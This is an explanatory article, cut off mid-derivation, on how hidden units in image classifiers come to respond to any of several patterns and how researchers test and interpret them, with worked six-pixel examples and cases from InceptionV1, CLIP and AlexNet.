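# Hidden units in image classifiers that respond to any of several patterns: how they form and how to read them

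## How one hidden unit can respond to this pattern or that one

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. If the program is a neural network, it has hidden units between the pixels and the scores. Each hidden unit, often called a neuron, computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Some hidden units in trained networks respond to one meaningful pattern, such as a loop or a vertical stroke, but many others respond to any of several patterns. A unit in a digit classifier may respond to either a 3 or an 8, and a unit in a photograph classifier may respond to either a cat's face or the front of a car. These OR-like units are hard to interpret because a high activation doesn't show which of the patterns was present. A weighted sum and a threshold are enough to produce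 an OR, up to a limit that we can calculate exactly in a few lines of arithmetic.

### A small digit classifier

The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. US Census Bureau employees wrote half of the digits in each set, and high-school students wrote the other half. Each image has a label from 0 to 9. It is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with values from 0 for white background to 255 for black ink. Programmers usually divide the values by 255, so each pixel runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on).

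A network with one hidden layer turns those 784 numbers into ten class scores. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel value x by a weight w of its own, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The result z is the unit's pre-activation. An activation function then turns z into the activation, the number the unit passes on. The most common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A unit fires when its activation is above zero, which happens when the weighted sum of the pixels is greater than −b. With a bias of −5, for example, the weighted sum must exceed 5 for the unit to fire, and a more negative bias raises this threshold.

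Each of the ten class scores is in turn a weighted sum of the hidden activations, and the weights in this sum are called output weights. When a hidden unit fires, it raises the score of a class if its output weight for that class is positive and lowers the score if the weight is negative. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. A network with 300 hidden units has 238,510 adjustable numbers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts them at small random values and repeatedly changes all of them a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training images.

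Adding a hidden layer improves accuracy. In the list of MNIST results that LeCun and colleagues keep, a network without a hidden layer gets 12.0 percent of the test digits wrong, a network with 300 hidden units 4.7 percent, and a later network with 800 hidden units 1.6 percent. MNIST stopped being hard long ago. In 2012, a committee of 35 convolutional networks, which scan small filters across the image, reached an error rate of 0.23 percent. MNIST remains useful because a person can look at every weight in a small network trained on it.

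### The weighted sum as a match between two pictures

A unit in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so arranging its weights in the same 28-by-28 grid as the pixels gives a picture, called the unit's weight image. The weighted sum measures how well the input matches this image. Ink on a pixel with a positive weight adds to the sum, ink on a pixel with a negative weight subtracts from it, and a blank pixel contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

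The ml4a tutorial *Looking inside neural nets* shows what such pictures look like after training. In a network with no hidden layer, where the pixels feed straight into the ten scores, the ten weight images resemble blurry digits. The one for 0 is bright around the rim and dark in the middle, because ink in the middle of the image is evidence against a 0. With a hidden layer of ten units, the resemblance is weaker. Some weight images still look roughly like digits, while others show half loops, diagonal lines or holes. According to the tutorial, this is because a weight leading straight into a class score affects only that class, whereas a hidden unit feeds all ten. A hidden unit therefore doesn't have to specialize in a single digit. If its output weights raise the scores of both 3 and 8, it can be useful by responding to either.

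A hidden unit can respond to either of two patterns because its activation depends on the weighted sum of the pixels, not on which pixels contributed to it. Two images with hardly any ink in common can reach the same sum through different pixels. The bias sets how high the sum must be for the unit to respond.

### How the bias chooses between AND and OR

The smallest case has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and a weight of 1 on both.

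| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Activation at bias 0 | Activation at bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At bias 0 the unit fires when at least one input is on, which is OR. At bias −1 it fires only when both are on, which is AND. The weights are the same in both columns. Any bias above −1 and up to 0 gives OR, and any above −2 and up to −1 gives AND. With a positive bias the unit fires even when both inputs are off, and at −2 or below it never fires.

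With more inputs, a unit can also apply conditions between OR and AND. If r inputs each have a weight of 1 and the bias is −(k − 1), the unit fires when at least k of them are on. Setting k = 1 gives OR, and k = r gives AND. Intermediate conditions, such as "at least four of these six pixels", matter for images because a pattern is a group of pixels and a slightly damaged copy should often still count.

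The AND formula, ReLU(x₁ + … + x_r − r + 1), appears in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026). Their method infers a logical formula from examples and then builds a network that computes it exactly. Networks trained on logical formulas by gradient descent use a looser version. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that the biases in such networks take whatever size suits the inputs, rather than exactly −1, and they call this soft Boolean logic.

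The AND column of the table contains only zeros and a one, but the OR column contains a 2 where a truth table would have a 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that no choice of weights and bias can correct this value while keeping the others in the column correct. Suppose that a single ReLU unit gives exactly 0 for no inputs and exactly 1 for either input alone. The first requirement forces b ≤ 0. The second forces w₁ + b = 1 and w₂ + b = 1, so both weights equal 1 − b. With both inputs on, the pre-activation is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, so the unit outputs at least 2.

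A disjunctive unit is a hidden unit that fires when any one of two or more distinct patterns is present, where a pattern is an arrangement of pixels or, in deeper layers, of earlier features. The OR is graded, because when the patterns add to the weighted sum, two of them together give a higher activation than either alone. The definition is useful only for units that stay inactive on many other images. A unit with a large positive bias fires for every 3, every 8 and a blank image, so it would be odd to call it a detector of 3 or 8.

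### Two patterns on six pixels

Real weight images are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that fits on a line. Take images of six pixels and two patterns that share one of them. Pattern A lights pixels 1, 2 and 3, and pattern B lights pixels 3, 4 and 5:

A = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

B = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0)

Give the unit a weight vector made of 0.6 of A and 0.3 of B. These two numbers are its pattern coefficients, the amounts of each pattern that the weights contain. Pixel 3 belongs to both patterns and receives both contributions:

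w = 0.6 A + 0.3 B = (0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0)

The weighted sum for A is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.1. For B it is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5. When both patterns are present, the first five pixels are all on and the sum is 2.7. That is more than either alone, but less than 2.1 + 1.5 = 3.6, because the patterns share pixel 3 and its weight is counted only once.

As before, the bias determines how the unit responds to these sums. With a bias of −1.4, the activations are 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.3 for both, so the unit is disjunctive. At −1.6, it still fires for A, but B alone is no longer enough. At −2.5, neither pattern is enough alone, and switching off any one of the five pixels lowers the sum to 2.4 or less, so the unit fires only when A and B are both complete. The same weights can therefore act as an OR, a detector that prefers A, or an AND, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing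 the bias.

The unit's weights contain twice as much of A as of B, but its weighted sums for the two patterns are 2.1 and 1.5, a ratio well below two to one, because the patterns overlap. Each pattern has three pixels and they share one, so A's sum is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 and B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3. Adding the bias of −1.4 gives activations of 0.7 and 0.1, a ratio of seven to one, which is too high. Recovering 0.6 and 0.3 from the activations therefore requires correcting for both the overlap and the bias.

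### Every blend of the two patterns fires as well

Suppose that a unit fires for A and for B. Mix the two images like a double exposure, with a share t of A and a share 1 − t of B, for any t between 0 and 1. The weighted sum of a mixture is the same mixture of the weighted sums, so the pre-activation of the blend is

t (w·A + b) + (1 − t)(w·B + b)

where w·A stands for the weighted sum for A. Both brackets are positive, because the unit fires for A and for B. The two shares cannot be negative and they add up to 1, so the whole expression is positive and the unit fires for the blend. In the six-pixel example the even blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Its weighted sum is 1.8, halfway between 2.1 and 1.5, and at a bias of −1.4 it produces an activation of 0.4.

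The same result can be described geometrically by treating each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The images for which the weighted sum equals −b form a flat boundary, and the unit fires for every image on one side of it. That side is a half-space, which is why *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) describes ReLU units as half-space detectors. A half-space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, adds that changing the bias slides the boundary parallel to itself, while the weights fix the direction it faces.

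A first-layer unit that fires for a certain 3 and a certain 8 must therefore fire for every blend of those two images, from a faint 3 on a strong 8 to the reverse, however it was trained. This applies only to blends of pixel values. A hand-drawn shape that a person would judge to be midway between a 3 and an 8 may put its ink on quite different pixels, so the unit may not fire for it. The images for which the unit does not fire also form a half-space, including its boundary, so if it does not fire for two images, it does not fire for any blend of them.

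### Why one unit cannot keep two patterns apart from their mixtures

Blends need grey pixels, and one might hope that a unit could at least be exact on pure black-and-white images. For an OR of single pixels it can, as far as firing or not firing goes. For an OR of patterns it usually cannot. The standard counterexample has four on/off inputs and the rule "(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)". Write each input as a string of four digits. The rule requires the unit to fire for 1100 and for 0011, and to stay silent for 1010 and for 0101. Firing for the first two means

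w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and w₃ + w₄ + b > 0

and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b > 0. Silence for the other two means

w₁ + w₃ + b ≤ 0 and w₂ + w₄ + b ≤ 0

and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b ≤ 0. The left-hand sides are identical, so both cannot hold. The pair that should fire and the pair that should not use each weight exactly once, and any increase that helps the first pair helps the second by the same amount. Nothing in the argument assumes positive weights, so inhibition does not offer a way out.

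Mathematicians studied this problem as the theory of threshold functions well before it mattered for image classifiers. A threshold function is a rule on on/off inputs that a weighted sum and a cut-off can compute. *A Complete Classification of Equational Classes of Threshold Functions Included in Clones* (Couceiro, Lehtonen and Schölzel, 2013) gives the geometric version, in which a flat boundary can separate the rule's true points (the inputs that make it true) from its false points. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) states the classical theorem that a rule is a threshold function if and only if no collection of true points has the same sum as an equally large collection of false points, repeats allowed. Finding two true points with the same sum as two false points is therefore enough to show that a rule is not a threshold function, and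 *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses this shortcut to rule out a whole family of candidates. Finding no such pairs doesn't prove that a rule is a threshold function, since some rules fail only when one compares larger collections. Of the 65,536 possible rules on four on/off inputs, only 1,882 are threshold functions.

Some mixed rules fit into one unit. "(x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃" works with weights 1, 1 and 2 and a bias of −1. The pair gives 2 − 1 = 1, x₃ alone gives 2 − 1 = 1, and x₁ or x₂ alone gives 1 − 1 = 0. For formulas that mention each input only once, Lozin and colleagues cite the general result that one unit suffices exactly when the formula can be built by attaching one input at a time with AND or OR. "(x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃" can be built this way, but the four-input rule can't, because its second half has to be attached as a pair.

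For patterns of pixels, this means that a single unit can fire for exactly the images that contain all of A or all of B only if one of the patterns has at most one pixel that the other lacks. Otherwise, swapping a pixel found only in A for one found only in B gives two hybrids that together use the same pixels as A and B, though neither contains a complete pattern. Two digits, or even two pen strokes, almost always fail this condition, because each has more than one pixel that the other lacks.

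The six-pixel patterns also fail the criterion. A and B each have two pixels that the other lacks, and exchanging A's pixel 2 for B's pixel 4 produces the hybrids {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5}.

| Pixels that are on | Complete pattern | Weighted sum | Activation at bias −1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 3, 4, 5 | B | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | A and B | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | neither | 1.8 | 0.4 |
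| 2, 3, 5 | neither | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Each hybrid scores 1.8, more than pattern B, so any bias that lets the unit respond to B also lets it respond to both hybrids. For these two patterns, rebalancing the weights can at best produce a tie. Using 0.45 of each pattern instead of 0.6 and 0.3 gives A, B and both hybrids the same score of 1.8.

Pixel 6 has a weight of zero and makes no difference, which leaves 32 on/off images of the other five pixels. At a bias of −1.4, the unit fires for 16 of them. Seven of the 16 contain a complete pattern and nine do not, so the unit would be a poor detector on random pixels. But if the images in the classifier's dataset only ever show a whole A, a whole B, both or a blank, the unit is right every time. How well a disjunctive unit works in a real network likewise depends on how often hybrids of its patterns appear.

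### Several units or a second layer

An exact OR of patterns needs more than one unit. The direct way is to detect each pattern separately and combine the results. In the six-pixel example, one unit detects A by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and another detects B by computing ReLU(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2). Each is an AND over three pixels and outputs 1 only for its complete pattern. The hybrid {1, 3, 4} has two pixels of A and two of B, so both units output 0. If both units have an output weight of 1 to the same class, that class's score rises by 1 for either pattern alone and by 2 for both together.

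The 2 is another case of the graded OR, this time in the class score. This is often harmless, but where it isn't, a third hidden unit that fires only when all five pixels are on, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 4), can bring the total back to 1 with an output weight of −1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios give two general recipes for the combining step. If s is the number of patterns present, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 0 when s is 0 and 1 otherwise, but it needs two units side by side. ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − s)) gives the same result with two units in sequence. Their networks compute the ANDs in one layer and the ORs in the next, and they assign a logical meaning to these small groups of units, not to every individual unit.

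The rule about blends also doesn't apply to the separate detectors. On a blend with a share t of A, the first unit's pre-activation is 2t − 1 and the second's is 1 − 2t. The combined response falls as the mixture becomes more even, reaches zero at half and half, and then rises again. With biases of −2.5 instead of −2, the response is zero for any blend between a quarter and three quarters of A. A unit in a second hidden layer that receives these two activations can therefore fire for A and for B but not in between, which no first-layer unit can do. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) describes the difference geometrically: a first-layer unit corresponds to one half-space of images, while a second-layer unit can correspond to a collection of half-spaces, depending on which first-layer units are active.

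## Kinds of disjunctive unit, and units that only look disjunctive

Disjunctive units differ in how their patterns are related. The patterns in a union over cases are versions of one thing, such as a dog's head facing left or right, while those in a polysemantic unit are unrelated, such as a cat's face and the front of a car. Much of what researchers know about both kinds comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier that Google introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced many of its units through the weights that connect them. They call any unit that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and distinguish the "real" multifaceted units, such as one for dog heads in any pose, from the polysemantic ones.

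Some units fire for as mixed a set of images as a disjunctive unit does, but without combining any patterns. A wheel detector fires for both cars and bicycles, and a unit suppressed by dogs may fire for everything else. These units and disjunctive ones can all look the same in a list of the images that activate them most, so telling them apart requires experimenting on the unit or examining its incoming weights.

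### Edge detectors that accept either contrast

The simplest union over cases appears in the second layer of InceptionV1. Many units in the first layer are Gabor filters, which have a stripe of positive weights next to a stripe of negative ones. A filter with the positive stripe on the left fires for an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right. Nearly every Gabor filter has a partner with the same weights but opposite signs, which fires for the reverse edge. Some second-layer units receive positive weights from both partners, so they fire for an edge whichever side is light. They also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position.

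An example with two pixels shows why this takes two layers. Suppose one first-layer unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At most one of them is above zero, so a second-layer unit that adds them computes |x₁ − x₂|. This is 1 for the edges (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for a plain black or plain white image. The average of the two edges, plain grey (0.5, 0.5), also gives 0. A single first-layer unit that fired for both edges would have to fire for this grey image too.

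The function |x₁ − x₂| is an XOR of two pixels, true when one or the other is on but not both. It is also an OR of two edge patterns that can never occur in the same place.

### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has about a hundred classes of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to snouts, fur and heads. Olah and colleagues found that some of these units form two mirrored pathways, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right, that span three layers. Units in each pathway receive positive weights from their own pathway in the layer below and negative weights from the other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing head. Units that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. The two pathways then meet in units that receive positive weights from both and fire for a head facing either way.

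The join also depends on position. A connection in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two units. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the left-facing unit's grid is a flipped copy of the right-facing unit's. The two regions of positive weight extend from the center in different directions, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads can fall on the same point.

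The inhibition between the pathways makes the joined unit more selective than a plain OR. Let l be the evidence that a head faces left and r the evidence that it faces right. If inhibition were exactly as strong as excitation, the pathways would output ReLU(l − r) and ReLU(r − l), and the joined unit would compute |l − r|, like the edge detector. It would then not respond to a jumble of dog parts that pointed equally in both directions. The real circuit does not follow this exactly. Olah and colleagues say only that it has "some XOR like properties", and they note that some dog parts also reach the later head detectors without passing through either pathway.

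A unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would have been easier to learn, so the researchers were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate one. They based their account on the strong weights and the images that activate each unit. Editing the weights and checking whether the joined unit changes as predicted would be a more direct test, which they listed as future work in 2020.

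### The cat-and-car unit

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55, is the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Researchers discovered it through feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to raise a unit's activation. One optimized image tends to show only one of the patterns a unit responds to, so *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes optimizing several images together, with a penalty for similarity. For most units, this produced variations on one theme, such as different kinds of ball, but for 4e:55 it produced cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the unit's patterns as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

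The optimized images suggest that the unit responds to cat faces and car fronts as different patterns, rather than to a feature they share, such as a pair of round shapes side by side. The images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They are better evidence about causes than photographs because everything in them is there because it raised the activation, whereas the whiskers in a photograph might merely accompany whatever the unit responds to. However, a person has to judge whether the images share a feature, and could miss a subtle one.

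Unit 4e:55 is arguably a union over cases for cat faces and cat legs, since both belong to the same animal, and only its response to cars makes it polysemantic. Such an unrelated mixture is unusual in this layer. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that units reacting to several unrelated concepts begin to appear one layer earlier, in 4d, but that the concepts sharing a unit in 4e are usually still visually similar.

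Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

### A unit for the word "you" and for bloody wounds

In some networks the architecture itself adds two patterns together. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, has a version whose image side is a residual network. In this design, a block of layers doesn't replace the activations it receives. It computes new values and adds them to the old ones, index by index:

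activation of unit k = ReLU(pₖ + qₖ)

Here pₖ is the activation of unit k before the block, carried forward by a shortcut, and qₖ is the block's output at the same index. For unit 34 of the final layer, the shortcut carries a response to the printed word "you", while the block responds mainly to bloody wounds. Since pₖ is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so a positive qₖ is enough to make the unit fire even when the word is absent. The sum therefore works as an OR without a bias.

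The two patterns contribute very unequally to a unit's activation. On an image optimized to activate unit 34, the shortcut supplies 99.66 percent of the activation, and the photographs that activate the unit most all show the word "you". Someone who looked only at those photographs would take the unit for a text detector and miss that it also responds to wounds. In unit 295, a shortcut that responds to daisies supplies 98 percent and a block that responds to monarch butterflies supplies 2 percent, and no butterflies appear among the unit's top images. Unit 11 is more balanced, at 85 percent babies and 15 percent American football, and both patterns are visible in what activates it.

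These percentages are rough because each comes from optimized images rather than a sample of photographs. They still suggest that strong mixtures are uncommon in this layer, since about 86 percent of its units get more than 90 percent of their input from the shortcut.

### Units that detect a part two classes share

A unit that responds to one simple thing can look polysemantic when it is described by a list of classes. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, encountered this when they fitted logical formulas to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent, then searched for a formula that closely matched those regions, using up to ten labelled concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT.

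They inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged 88 meaningful and 40, or 31 percent, polysemantic. But 28 of the 88 meaningful units had formulas whose terms look unrelated. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which all three objects have. The search could only describe it as an OR because the labels did not include vertical rails. Someone judging by the terms alone would have counted 68 of the 128 units, or 53 percent, as polysemantic.

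Even the lower figure needs some caution, because the formulas fit the units loosely. On average, the overlap between formula and unit was only about a tenth of the area that the two covered together. The formulas also describe only a unit's strongest responses, so they could miss a weak second pattern like the wounds in CLIP.

Optimized images can mislead in the same way. One such image suggested that unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1 detects the tops of dog heads. *Feature Visualization* compared several different optimized images for the unit and found that some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with about the right color and texture.

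Removing the shared part and checking whether the unit still fires is not enough to tell whether it is disjunctive, as the six-pixel example shows. Patterns A and B share pixel 3 in that example. The table compares its disjunctive unit (bias −1.4) with a unit that detects only pixel 3 (weight 1, bias −0.5).

| Image | Pixels that are on | Disjunctive unit | Shared-part detector |
|---|---|---|---|
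| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A without the shared part | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B without the shared part | 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared part alone | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A without one of its own pixels | 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Removing pixel 3 stops both units from firing, because the disjunctive unit also can't reach its threshold without it. Showing pixel 3 alone or removing a pixel that only A has distinguishes them. A unit that keeps firing without the shared part must also be responding to something else, but one that stops firing could be either kind.

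Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, applied tests of this kind to real units. They picked units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, that respond similarly to left and right views of an object. For each of 225 objects, they found the pixels that contributed most to such a unit's response. Keeping only those pixels preserved the unit's pattern of responses across views, and greying them out destroyed it. They also cut the important regions into patches and shuffled them, which destroyed the object's overall shape but largely preserved the symmetric responses.

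Much of AlexNet's tolerance for left and right therefore comes from local parts, regardless of how they are arranged. Some of these parts, like a car's wheel, look the same in both views, so a unit can respond to them in either view without an OR. Others, like a nose in profile, change direction, so the union has to form at the level of the part, for example when a later unit adds up detections of noses facing either way. In this respect AlexNet seems closer to the easy option, which the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 doesn't use.

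Another approach is to check whether the same inputs drive the unit every time it fires. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and estimates how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation on each image. The estimate is the lower unit's activation multiplied by the gradient of the upper unit's activation with respect to it. For a first-layer unit that fires, this is pixel times weight. In the six-pixel example, the contributions are (0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0) for B, whereas the shared-part detector gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for both. *PURE* then clusters images with similar contributions and turns each cluster into a "virtual" unit with a narrower meaning.

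In this way Dreyer and colleagues divided one unit into lipstick and boars and another into hairy dogs and mazes. They set the number of clusters in advance, usually to two, so the method returns two clusters even for a unit that responds only to coral. The evidence for separate causes is the distance between the clusters. Some cases are ambiguous, such as a unit that split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which could be two patterns or one. Well-separated clusters also can't show whether a unit is polysemantic, since a union of left-facing and right-facing heads has separate causes too.

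### Units that detect the absence of a class

A unit that fires for every class except one is easy to mistake for a disjunctive unit. In a pruned digit network, for example, some units fire for everything that is not a 0. If there are three classes, each with its own single pixel, a unit that computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃), or "class 2 or class 3", fires for the same classes as one that computes ReLU(1 − x₁), or "not class 1".

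| Image | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | "2 or 3" | "not 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Classes 1 and 2 together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two units respond identically on a dataset where each image shows only one class. They respond differently to a blank image, and to an image of class 2 with the pixel of class 1 added.

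*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines absence detection by the second of these tests. A unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers its activation. The unit needs negative weights from whatever detects the concept, and positive input to keep it active when the concept is absent. In the "not 1" unit, the bias provides this positive input. Another pattern can also provide it, so one unit may respond to the presence of one thing and the absence of another.

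Researchers trained a small network to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel. Images in both classes also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colors. The output for "no green" learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. Standard explanation methods highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which would suggest that the output detects red or blue, even though those colors were equally common in both classes. The green pixel appeared only when the researchers looked for the inputs that lowered the activation most.

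The same test works on photographs. For each unit in the final layer of several ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the unit least. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with the random patch and to 0.03 with the chosen one. Pasting alone has little effect, so the drop comes from what the patch shows. In three ResNet-50 units that they examined closely, the suppressing patches came from classes similar to the one the unit favored. One unit for border collies responded less when parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed, were visible.

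Many of the formulas that Mu and Andreas fitted to units contain a NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Hesse and colleagues tested these by pasting patches of the negated concepts into images, and activations fell no further than with random patches. A NOT in a fitted formula therefore means only that the unit's active regions don't overlap with the concept, not that the concept inhibits the unit. Similarly, an OR means only that the active regions overlap with several concepts. It doesn't show that each concept would activate the unit by itself.

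### Whether the OR belongs to the network or to the description

Even if a unit passes all these tests and does respond to two separate patterns, it is open to dispute whether the network uses the OR or an observer has merely grouped the images that way. In one example from this debate, a network has to name the object in a picture, which is a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Researchers examine the network on twenty pictures. They could describe its hidden layer with two properties (blue or red, and egg or cube), with four cases, one for each kind of object, or with twenty memorized pictures. All three descriptions can fit the twenty pictures equally well.

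Whether a unit looks disjunctive depends on how we describe it. We can describe a unit that fires for blue things as detecting one property, as an OR of "blue egg or blue cube", or as an OR of about ten pictures. These descriptions imply different responses to new inputs. A unit that measures blueness should fire for a blue pyramid, while a unit that joins a blue-egg detector and a blue-cube detector need not. Describing a network by cases can be useful even if it computes with properties, much as programmers test software by dividing the possible inputs into groups that should behave alike. But if the description differs from what the network computes, the description may be wrong for inputs that nobody has tried.

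Olah and colleagues believe that networks consist of meaningful features that researchers can study and understand, though they call this claim speculative. They offer seven kinds of evidence that a unit detects what it seems to detect, using curve detectors as the example:

- images optimized to activate the unit show curves
- so do the photographs that activate it most
- it responds as expected to artificial curves
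- as a curve rotates, the unit stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts
- its incoming weights spell out a way of detecting curves
- later units use it for things made of curves, such as circles
- a circuit with weights set by hand to do the same job behaves much like the original

The last three kinds of evidence concern how the network builds and uses the unit, and these bear most directly on the dispute.

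By that standard, the OR in the dog-head unit belongs to the network, because separate units for left- and right-facing heads inhibit each other and a later unit adds them. An observer who described the final unit as "dog head in any pose" would be right about most of its behavior but would miss how it works. The two descriptions also imply different responses to a dog that looks straight at the camera. A strict union of left and right, with strong inhibition between them, should respond weakly, while a detector of dog heads in any pose should respond fully. The direct connections that skip the two pathways might make up the difference. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering dog heads from different angles with a 3D model, which would settle how the unit responds.

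An experiment by Farzmahdi and colleagues also suggests that left-right unions form because the task calls for them. They trained networks of the same design on photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. When a mirrored 7 was labeled as a 7, the later layers responded alike to left and right views, even of faces and cars that the networks had never seen. When the mirrored digits were labeled as ten additional classes, the effect was weak. The pictures were the same, so the labels must account for the difference. The study measured the activity of whole layers, so the results don't show that any particular unit was a union, but they make it hard to argue that the grouping exists only in the observer's mind.

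Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he questions the view that everything a network computes breaks down into directions in its activations, each with one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. He accepts that networks represent many things this way but doubts that they represent everything this way. His examples come mostly from language models, but the objections also apply to single units in image classifiers. One objection is that no clear line separates simple concepts from compound ones. "Dog" could be a single concept or an OR of all the breeds. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, it has six true features, but a method that looks for more may return the nine combinations, making "red" an OR of red circle, red triangle and red square.

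Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. He warns that the inputs that activate a feature most can suggest a narrower role than the one it plays in a particular circuit. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", and that the strong view had become much less common among researchers.

His objection has some force against the dog-head unit. We can't tell from the unit whether "dog head" is one concept or two, and researchers could divide it further by breed or snout length. But the objection doesn't undermine the circuit evidence, which is already a claim about use. Whether we count one concept or two, the network computes left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then passes on a signal that no longer distinguishes them.

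For 4e:55 the objection matters more. The OR is real in the sense that cat faces and car fronts each activate the unit, in newly optimized images as well as familiar photographs, so the unit hasn't just memorized a list of pictures. But no ImageNet class means "cat or car", and it is hard to see why later layers would treat the two alike. Olah and colleagues don't claim that they do. They view a feature as a direction that may run through many units, and a polysemantic unit as one where several features overlap. InceptionV1, for example, spreads a car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers could then tell a cat from a car by using other units that respond to only one of them. If that is right, the network stores both patterns in 4e:55 but never uses "cat or car" as a category. The unit's outgoing weights would help to test this. If "cat or car" is a category, the unit should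 affect later units in the same way whichever pattern is present. If the unit only stores both patterns, it should feed later cat units and later car units that each need input from other units to rule out the wrong pattern.

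## How gradient descent adds several patterns to one unit

A first-layer unit can acquire two patterns because training adds images of two classes to its input weights. At each step, gradient descent adds some of the images for which the unit fires to these weights and subtracts others. The unit's output weights determine the sign and size of each image's contribution. If the output weights for 3 and 8 are both high, gradient descent adds images of both digits.

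### The update for a single unit

Take a network with one hidden layer and look at one of its units. On an image x of class y, let z = w·x + b be its pre-activation, h = ReLU(z) its activation, v_c its output weight for class c, and s_c the score of that class. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_0) + … + exp(s_9))

The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is L = −log p_y. It is zero when the true class has probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient follows in four steps:

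1. A small rise in the score s_c changes L by p_c times that rise, or by p_y − 1 times it if c is the true class.
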